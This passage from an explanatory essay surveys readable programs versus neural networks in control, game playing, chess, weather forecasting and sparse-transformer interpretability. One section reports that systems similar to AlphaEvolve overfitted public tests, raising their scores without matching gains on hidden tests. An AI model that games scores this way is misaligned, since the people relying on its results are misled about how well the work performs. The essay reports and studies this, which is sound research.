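The original experiment used β = 1. Halving β reduces the reward for speed relative to the reward for staying in the middle of the track. All the networks that learned the harder training track with this reward also finished the two new tracks paired with it. On one of these, they averaged 2:46 a lap, compared with 3:19 for the program. Of the networks that learned the easier training track, 76% finished one new track and 69% finished the other.

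Only 13 of 30 training runs for the cautious networks learned the easier track, and only 4 of 15 learned the harder one. The networks were also slower than the program on the easier track, at 77 seconds a lap. Still, the experiment undermines the claim that controllers crash on new tracks because they are neural networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues found a similar explanation in Karel, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a grid. Earlier work had trained programs and networks on small grids and then tested them on 100 by 100 grids. The programs kept their perfect scores on two of the five tasks, while networks that saw the whole grid scored close to zero on all five. These networks had apparently struggled because they received too much information. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network its previous action and sparse observations like those the programs used,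 it scored perfectly on four tasks in the large grid. On the fifth, both the programs and the network failed almost completely.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on some tasks. They suggest testing tasks that require a stack, a memory from which the last item stored comes out first. A program can implement a stack in a few lines of code, but neural networks have trouble learning to use one.

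### Measuring simulatability

Tests on one racing game aren't enough to tell which kind of readable policy works best. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) used 16 tasks, including landing a spacecraft, making simulated robots run and playing four Atari games. It trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate expert neural networks on these tasks, a method called distillation. The small policies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums) and neural networks with at most two layers of 16 neurons.

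To compare such different policies without asking people to read them, Kohler and colleagues measured the time each policy takes to choose one action and its size in bytes. They used time to estimate the effort of following a single decision and size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy, which correspond to Lipton's two versions of simulatability. They first "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out in order. Without this step, policies of the same kind but very different sizes got almost the same score, because library functions hid the calculations.

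Their printed example is a policy for the car in the valley. It multiplies the car's position and velocity by constants to get one total for each of three actions, then takes the action with the largest total:

- left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- no push: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, near the bottom of the valley and moving right, the totals are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At velocity −0.02 it pushes left. The policy therefore does roughly the same as Orfanos's one-line rule, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to see this. Counting bytes or milliseconds doesn't capture that difference. Kohler and colleagues validate their measures by showing that the measures lead to conclusions similar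 to those of earlier studies with people, for example that larger trees are harder to understand.

No kind of policy offered the best trade-off between reward and simulatability on every task. A small neural network did best at landing the spacecraft, and a tree did best at the Atari game Pong. Trees were quick to follow, but a network with a similar number of parameters could be shorter to read in full. Simpler policies were not always worse. On the spacecraft task, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only the fairly simple policies won.

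None of the small policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game in which the policy has 180 inputs, compared with 20 in Pong. Across all tasks, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how large and slow a good policy had to be. But the largest trees had about 128 nodes, so the result doesn't rule out that a longer program could solve Seaquest and still be readable.

### Letting a language model propose the code

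Verma and colleagues had to know in advance that good driving programs contain PID controllers. Language models are trained on so much code that they can suggest programs without a sketch. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used this ability to search for single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs thousands of suggestions from the language model, where FunSearch used millions.

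To use AlphaEvolve, the user provides a working but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, shows it to a language model together with other successful attempts and their scores, and asks for an edit. It then runs and scores the edited program, and adds it to the database if it is promising. It runs easy tests first so that bad programs fail quickly.

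The language model that writes these programs is opaque, but the finished programs run without it, unlike software that calls a language model during execution.

Google's data centres use a simple rule found by AlphaEvolve to help Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. An obvious alternative would have been a policy network trained by deep reinforcement learning. The company says it values readable code because engineers can interpret it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. These advantages matter a great deal in a system where one bad decision could affect many services at once. The 0.7% is the company's own figure and doesn't measure how the rule compares with a network.

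Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Separately, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. These results show that automatic search can find excellent programs. But people had set most of the earlier records, so the results are little evidence of how much performance is lost by requiring programs to be interpretable.

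Reading the code also doesn't always explain the result. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), most of the evolved programs searched for a mathematical object rather than describing it. In other cases, the code builds a neural network. Novikov and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that defines and trains an image classifier, in which AlphaEvolve edits the number and width of the layers. These edits are readable, but the trained classifier is still opaque. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a neural network that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and so reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

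### Games written as code

Language models can also write a program that simulates how a world works and let a standard algorithm make the decisions. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game in English and records of a few games played with random moves. The model had to write the game as a Python program, which they call a code world model. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such a program needs functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, identify the next player, calculate the payoffs and show each player what they are allowed to see. For card games, it also needs a function that guesses hidden cards consistent with what a player has seen so far.

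Lehrach and colleagues turned every recorded move into a test. If the program predicted the wrong position or allowed an illegal move, the language model received the error message and tried again, until all tests passed or the budget ran out. Monte Carlo tree search then chose the moves by using the program to play out many possible continuations, concentrating on the moves that turned out well. The language model also wrote functions that estimate how good a position is, and a tournament between them decided which one to keep.

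They compared this player with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, which chose its moves directly. They used ten games, including five with hidden information and four newly invented so that no model could have seen them in training. The code-based player did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten. Language models that choose moves directly often make illegal ones, which a correct program rules out.

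The opponent was a general language model, which is a fairly weak neural player. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained for a particular game can play it strongly. The code-based player is also only partly readable. People can check the rules line by line, but each move depends on too many simulated continuations to work out by hand.

Tests on random games can miss errors in the rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage of code over direct play in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but showed that a program can pass all such tests and still be inadequate for good play. If a special rule applies in one position out of 10,000 and the tests cover 1,000 independent positions, the tests have a 90% chance of never involving the rule. Strong players, however, may aim for exactly those positions. Someone who knows the game could notice the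 missing rule by reading the program, whereas a network that had learned the same mistake would have no readable rules to check.

### Scores and inputs

All of these searches depended on a score that a computer could calculate quickly. A simulator can time thousands of laps, and a computer can check a mathematical construction. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve therefore can't be used for tasks that need manual experiments. It would be much harder to automatically score a program for comforting a grieving relative or writing a good poem.

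Even a problem with a precise answer may need a lot of work before a computer can score attempts to solve it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting what the system rewarded. Automatic search therefore saves people from writing the program, but shifts part of the work to describing what the program should do.

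A search can also find programs that score higher without being better at the intended task. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and programming contests. For some contest runs, they rescored the best programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs had improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the hidden ones. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

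The inputs were also meaningful before the search began, like the columns of a loan table. Verma and colleagues used sensors that directly measure quantities such as engine speed and distance from the centre line, and left the racing simulator's camera images for future work. Kohler and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that lists the objects on the screen, so the policy for Pong did not have to find the ball among thousands of pixels.

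With such inputs, a short formula can be enough. Driving round a track mostly requires repeating a few corrections, and the rules of a new board game fit on a page. Tasks that need broad knowledge don't have such short solutions.

### Whether people can read what the search writes

In the racing experiment, the sketch and a preference for fewer branches kept the programs simple. Language models write in general-purpose languages, and scoring their programs only on performance does not reward clarity. *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025), a workshop talk, examined what people would have to do to understand FunSearch's programs for bin packing. In this problem, items arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it.

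One of FunSearch's programs, for bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100, is a function of about 25 lines. It gives each bin a priority that depends on how much space would remain after adding the item, with eleven different cases. Herrmann and Pallez reduced these to a simple rule:

- If some bin would have at most 7 units left, use the fullest such bin.
- Otherwise, use the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be an empty one.

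The rule makes sense because no item is smaller than 20. A gap of 15 units would stay empty, so it is better to leave either almost no space or enough for another item. Once Herrmann and Pallez understood this, they could adapt the rule to other ranges of item sizes. If the smallest item has size x, they replace 7 with x/3 and 21 with x + 1. The original program doesn't show how to make this change.

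A second program has only five lines but is harder to understand. It scores each bin using squares and cubes, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list, as if the order of the bins mattered. After plotting its behaviour, Herrmann and Pallez concluded that it roughly follows three rules: fill a bin exactly if possible; otherwise use the emptiest open bin that would keep more than about 20 units free; if there is none, open a new bin. They argue that every idea in the evolved programs they examined fits into one line of Python, which the language models never found, and that it takes an expert in the problem to see this.

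They also looked at how other researchers had used the result. Of 485 papers that cited FunSearch, about ten proposed a new bin-packing rule written by a language model and compared it with FunSearch's. Only five of those printed their best rule, and code that people could read doesn't help much if most researchers report only its score.

Longer searches seem to add numerical constants more than new ideas. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many constants. The contest programs started large and stayed about the same size. Edits most often changed constants, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score. About 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage of programs.

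Much of this late tuning was unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted their constants with a standard optimiser, using only 24 trials per program. The tuned programs did at least as well as the best program of the whole run in 13 of 15 comparisons. Engineers could therefore stop the search sooner, keep the simpler structure and adjust a few labelled constants at the end.

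They can also reward clarity directly. Novikov and colleagues suggest asking a language model to grade each program's simplicity and adding that grade to the score. This resembles the penalty per rule in CORELS, except that a language model grades simplicity, and its grades may not match the judgement of the engineers who have to maintain the code.

Understanding one program may also be of limited use, because the next search may produce a different one. For each of 36 cases in which a run had found a new best program, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, and in the median case they reached 76% of the original score, but they were almost never the same program.

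## What happened in chess and weather forecasting

No team had spent many years on the readable programs in these experiments, and some of the models they were compared with were weak. In chess and weather forecasting, experts improved readable programs for decades, and anyone could check their performance in games or against the next day's weather. Neural networks therefore had to beat some of the best software that people had written by hand.

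### Search and evaluation in chess

A chess program, or engine, has two main parts. The search works through possible moves and replies. The evaluation scores each position the search reaches, with a positive number if White is better and a negative number if Black is. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo divides the work in a similar way.

Suppose White has two possible moves and the engine looks one reply ahead. After move A, Black can reach positions worth +1 or +0.5 to White. Black will choose +0.5, so that is what A is worth. If the engine then finds that Black can answer move B with a position worth −1, it can stop looking at B, because no other reply could make B better than A. The engine then repeats the search one move deeper each time until its time runs out.

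Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers have developed since 2008, also skips moves that merely look bad and looks further ahead after important ones, such as checks. The Stockfish team estimates that version 15.1, when searching 50 half-moves deep, considers only about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available at each step. Stockfish can therefore miss a short forced checkmate that a plain search would find, but a plain search would get only about ten half-moves deep.

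The crudest evaluation counts pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that chess probably has no simple and exact evaluation, but that the principles good players use could provide a rough one. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, prints part of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation for the middle game, which had roughly this form:

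evaluation = pieces + their squares + pawn structure + mobility + threats + space + king safety + …

Most terms are White's total minus Black's. Someone who wanted to know why Stockfish scored one position higher than another could compare the terms one by one, as with an EBM. Chess experts chose the terms, and the developers adjusted the numbers in them by having versions of the engine play each other thousands of times.

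Stockfish was still improving in this form. According to the Stockfish team, version 11, from January 2020, was 50 Elo points stronger than the previous version and 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, DeepMind's neural network for chess. Better search may account for part of these gains.

### A small network takes over the evaluation

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network called NNUE to evaluate positions. Programmers had first used NNUE for shogi, or Japanese chess. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (Goucher, 2021) explains how it worked. The inputs were about 41,000 yes-or-no facts for each king, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". The first layer turned these facts into 256 numbers per king, and three small layers turned those into one score. The network had about 10.5 million weights, nearly all of them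 in the first layer.

An ordinary move changes only two of the facts for each king, or three if it captures a piece. The engine could therefore update the first layer with a few additions and subtractions instead of recalculating it. Even so, the network cut Stockfish's speed from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million.

The better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games in which the neural version won 40%, lost 14% and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo points. With twice as much time per game and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points.

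The developers had trained the network on scores that the hand-written version produced by searching deeply from millions of positions. So a readable program could already calculate the scores that the network imitates, but it needed thousands of evaluations per position. That was too slow for an engine that has to judge millions of positions a second, whereas the network could approximate each score in one step.

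Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions on the same processor. The times are for each player's whole game, with a small addition per move:

| Version | Released | Evaluation | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2 min 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | hand-written | 3,032 | 3,279 | 3,309 |
| 11 | January 2020 | hand-written | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | neural and hand-written | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
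| 18 | January 2026 | neural | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |

In the fastest games, Stockfish gained 168 rating points in the eight months between versions 11 and 12, more than in the three years before. In the slowest games, it gained only 90. A deeper search may make up for some of the weakness of a hand-written evaluation, but slower games also end in more draws, which shrinks rating differences.

### Removing the old code

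For three years Stockfish used both evaluations. The hand-written one was faster, so the engine kept it for positions where one side was so far ahead in pieces that accuracy hardly mattered. The developers deleted it in the summer of 2023. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, which gives their explanation, calls it "probably the best of its class", but it made up about a quarter of the code, and removing it weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo points.

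Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 rating points behind the neural one by then. The neural version would therefore be expected to score about 81% of the points in a match between them. The hand-written version was still strong. In an informal test described in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Stockfish 16 without its network ranked among the top 14 or 15 engines.

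A small network overtook an evaluation that experts had spent years writing and constantly testing. That is good evidence of what people can achieve by hand, but it doesn't rule out a better readable evaluation. The developers stopped improving the hand-written code when they adopted the network, so part of the 250-point gap comes from three more years of work on only the network version. FunSearch and similar systems, which might have found better evaluation code automatically, appeared only after the developers had abandoned the hand-written code.

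Some of the old chess knowledge has since returned as inputs to the network. In version 18, the Stockfish team added inputs that describe which pieces are under threat, and reported a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. In version 19, released in September 2026, the team removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns, for a gain of up to 44 points. Both gains also include the effects of other changes. The hand-written evaluation already had terms for threats and pawn structure, but training now determines how much they matter.

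People still write Stockfish's search as ordinary code, and it contributes much of the program's strength. Stockfish's main rival for years, Leela Chess Zero, relies on a much larger network and examined only about 40,000 positions per second when Goucher compared the two. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Leela in a cup final in January 2026 with seven wins, three losses and twelve draws. So the best chess program combines a readable search with an evaluation that engineers can't read. Nobody could follow the search by hand for even one move, but a developer can change one of its rules and measure the effect.

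### Teaching a network's ideas to grandmasters

If people could understand what a chess network has learned, they might be able to write some of it into a readable program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each number in a layer of the network's internal activity z. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with slightly worse ones it had considered, and searched for a v that satisfied

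v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

for as many pairs as possible, while keeping most of the numbers in v at zero. The product v · z is high when the concept is present, so such a v might represent a plan that the preferred lines share.

Many lists of numbers can meet this condition without representing anything useful, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. They also removed concepts that could be described well using the patterns of activity that human games produce in the network, since people probably knew those already.

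Four top grandmasters then solved, without help, puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set.

People can therefore learn something from a network that they had not learned from human chess. But four players are too few to separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style, and the experiment measured puzzle solving, not playing strength. Because the grandmasters learned from examples, they may find the right move more often and still be unable to state a rule that a programmer could add to an evaluation function. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the network's advantage could be reproduced in readable code.

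### How a physical forecasting model works

Weather forecasting started with better theory than chess, because physicists know the laws that govern moving air. A physical forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. The main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces some of the world's best forecasts, uses boxes about 9 km wide in 137 layers. It calculates how each box affects its neighbours over a few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date.

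For example, suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows from a neighbouring box 9 km away that is one degree colder. In seven and a half minutes the air moves 4.5 km, half the distance between the boxes, so the temperature falls by about half a degree. Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks doing calculations like this by hand to produce a six-hour forecast for a day in 1910, and predicted a far larger change in pressure than occurred.

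Clouds, showers and gusts are often smaller than a box, so the model can't calculate them directly from the laws of physics. Modellers use approximations instead, called parametrisations. A common one for the heat that passes from the sea into the air is

heat flow = C × air density × heat capacity × wind speed × (sea temperature − air temperature)

With C = 0.001, a wind of 10 metres per second and a sea two degrees warmer than the air, this gives about 24 watts per square metre. C stands for the combined effect of waves and turbulence. Modellers estimate it from measurements, and they adjust many such numbers until the forecasts improve. Specialists can read a physical model much as they can read an operating system, and can trace an error to the part that handles clouds, for instance. But some of the numbers in that part were chosen only because they improve the forecasts.

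Physical models have improved steadily. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimates that forecasts have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Part of this progress came from faster computers, which let models use smaller grid boxes. Halving the width of the boxes requires four times as many columns and time steps half as long, so the computation increases about eightfold.

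### Learned forecasts

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, contains no equations of motion. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained it on 39 years of past weather. GraphCast was more accurate than the European Centre's main physical model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip, whereas the physical model needs a supercomputer.

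The European Centre then built its own learned system, AIFS, and put it into regular service in February 2025. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate than physical models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. It also reported that AIFS used about a thousandth of the physical model's energy per forecast, although AIFS works on a much coarser grid. In July 2025 it added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts, again with gains of up to 20%. These results are convincing because the centre also develops the physical model that AIFS outperformed, and had good reason to make that model as accurate as it could.

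But the learned systems still depend on the physical model. Weather stations and satellites leave large gaps, so the centre uses its physical model to combine their measurements into a complete estimate of the state of the atmosphere. GraphCast and AIFS learned from decades of these estimates, and they start each forecast from a new one. Stockfish's first network also depended on readable code, because its training scores came from the hand-written evaluation. In both fields, the network beat a readable program that had helped produce its training data.

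The way developers score forecasts can also favour networks. GraphCast's training minimised the average squared error, which favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 10 or 30 metres per second, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20, a wind speed that will not occur. Forecasts learned this way become blurred at longer lead times, while a physical model still predicts sharp storms and has a larger squared error when it puts them in the wrong place.

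### Weather outside the record

Physical models have done better than neural networks on weather more extreme than anything in the networks' training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares the European Centre's physical model with GraphCast and two other families of learned models. The physical model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast times. The networks predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

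Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the reason more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* When they removed all strong cyclones from the training data of a network called FourCastNet, it failed to forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the network could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The laws of motion apply to a record storm as they do to any other, but the patterns a network has learned may not apply if its training data included nothing comparable.

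A model that is more accurate on average can still fail to warn a city of an unprecedented heatwave, so average accuracy isn't enough to choose between the two kinds of model. A forecasting centre can reduce this risk by running both, as the European Centre does, but then it has to keep paying for the physical model.

### Physics with a learned correction

NeuralGCM, developed mainly at Google, keeps the physical equations for the large-scale movement of air and uses a neural network for what those equations leave out. In simplified form,

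change in the atmosphere = equations of motion + network's estimate of everything else

The network replaces the parametrisations for clouds, radiation and turbulence, which were the least certain parts of the physical model. The whole program runs during training, so the network learns corrections that stay useful over several days of simulated weather.

*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) found that NeuralGCM was competitive with the best learned models for forecasts of one to ten days. Its range of possible forecasts was about as good as that of the European Centre's physical model up to 15 days ahead. Given observed sea temperatures, it could also simulate several decades of climate, with realistic numbers and paths of tropical cyclones, using a small fraction of the usual computation.

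So keeping the equations of motion readable reduced accuracy little, if at all, over these periods. But the unreadable part still limits what the model can do. Kochkov and colleagues report that NeuralGCM can't be relied on in climates very different from today's, because the network learned its estimates from past weather, although the equations would still hold.

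## Neural networks trained to be readable

Stockfish, GraphCast and NeuralGCM use networks trained for accuracy, not readability. Some researchers instead restrict a network during training so that people can understand it more easily afterwards. They hope the network can still learn from data, so that they don't have to write chess principles or equations of motion by hand.

### Setting most weights to zero

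Removing most of a network's connections is one way to make it more readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, tried this with small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each token, and every layer can read and add to these channels. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons that process each token separately. The others are attention layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

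In a normal, or dense, transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In the sparse models described in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), most weights are zero, which removes the corresponding connections and leaves each neuron with only a few dozen. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many channels, which should reduce superposition.

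After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the weights furthest from zero in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and removed weights gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also gave the models a table of which token tends to follow which, so that the remaining weights didn't have to store that information.

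Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by larger language models, then tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because different code follows each.

For every task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A second round of training learned an on-off switch for each node, meaning a neuron or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel. A node that is switched off stays at its average value, so it carries no information about the current text. This training penalised wrong answers and the number of nodes left on, until the circuit just reached a fixed target for

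loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

The target was usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

### The trade-off curve

When a sparse and a dense model predicted Python code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The circuits were also necessary, since the model did badly on a task when Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit for that task.

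Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, because there were more possible connections to choose from during training. So a large sparse network can be more capable and easier to read than a small one.

But this stopped working well once models had more than a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the problem as unsolved. Training on more text didn't help either, since it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

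### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 connections. For the unfinished line `print("hello`, it works like this:

1. At the opening quote, one neuron in the first layer is active for either kind of quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. After "hello", an attention unit in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote. It copies the second neuron's value from there to the current token.
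3. The copied value is positive, which makes a closing double quote more likely. A negative value would make a closing single quote more likely.

The two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without already knowing the task.

Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or, for a list inside a list, two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, so the circuit correctly predicts one closing bracket. Two in ten give 0.2, so it correctly predicts two. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

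Anyone who understands this method can predict when it will fail. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should make it wrongly close the list with two. Gao and colleagues found both errors. The extracted circuit, the complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability all failed on long lists.

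These circuits still took a lot of work to understand. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. In the third, which tracks a variable's type, they could explain only part of the calculation. The bracket diagram has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but the channels in it have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217.

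### Whether the circuits describe the model

A circuit can do a task without showing how the whole model does it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

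Drori then tried pruning on a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Nothing in the training stories would have taught the model this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes. Pruning can apparently assemble a circuit that the model never used if there are enough nodes to choose from.

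Pruning can also find the wrong method for a real task. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", which refers to Leo. If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the pronoun that matches Leo's name or the one opposite to Mia's gender. Drori pruned one model 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model still gave the correct word a probability of 81%.

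Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. Using zero produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests. The bracket circuit is more convincing than its size alone suggests, because it predicted errors in the complete model.

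### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to start with a single weight instead of a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, for example "the current word is import or from". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

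recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.300, removing the weight raises it to 2.310, and restoring the weight where the rule applies brings it down to 2.301. The recovery is then 0.9. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. Without the last condition, a rule that always applied would pass with a perfect recovery score.

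They tested every rule on text that the language model hadn't seen when writing it:

| Model | Nonzero weights explained on one new text | Reliably explained across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same design and were trained on the same stories. A conference abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the more generous rates, 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

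Weights with a large effect were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of them passed the strict test. One neuron that responds to numbers had nine input weights, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. But the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and most of them depend on only one or two tokens. Most of the nonzero weights, which do all the computing, failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of a sparse model's weights are still accounted for, because the zero weights need no explanation.

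### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Sparse models can predict equally well, but they are not competitive because users are unlikely to accept that much extra computation when a dense model could do the same job.

In a forum post about the paper, leogao (2025), its lead author, describes the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a sparse equivalent would need

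3 × 10²³ × 100 = 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²³ × 1,000 = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Training a readable GPT-3 might therefore take somewhat more computation than GPT-4 at the low end, or more than half as much as Grok 4 at the high end. A large laboratory could afford that once, for research, but every answer from the finished model would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as one from the original GPT-3. Gao and colleagues measured this ratio on small models, so it could be quite different at the size of GPT-3.

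Part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. In principle, a computer could skip every multiplication by zero, so a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would need very few operations for its size. But AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In the sparsest models, only about 33 of the 32,768 weights in a 128 by 256 block would be nonzero. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second with its block circuits, but only about 60 trillion with its more flexible ones.

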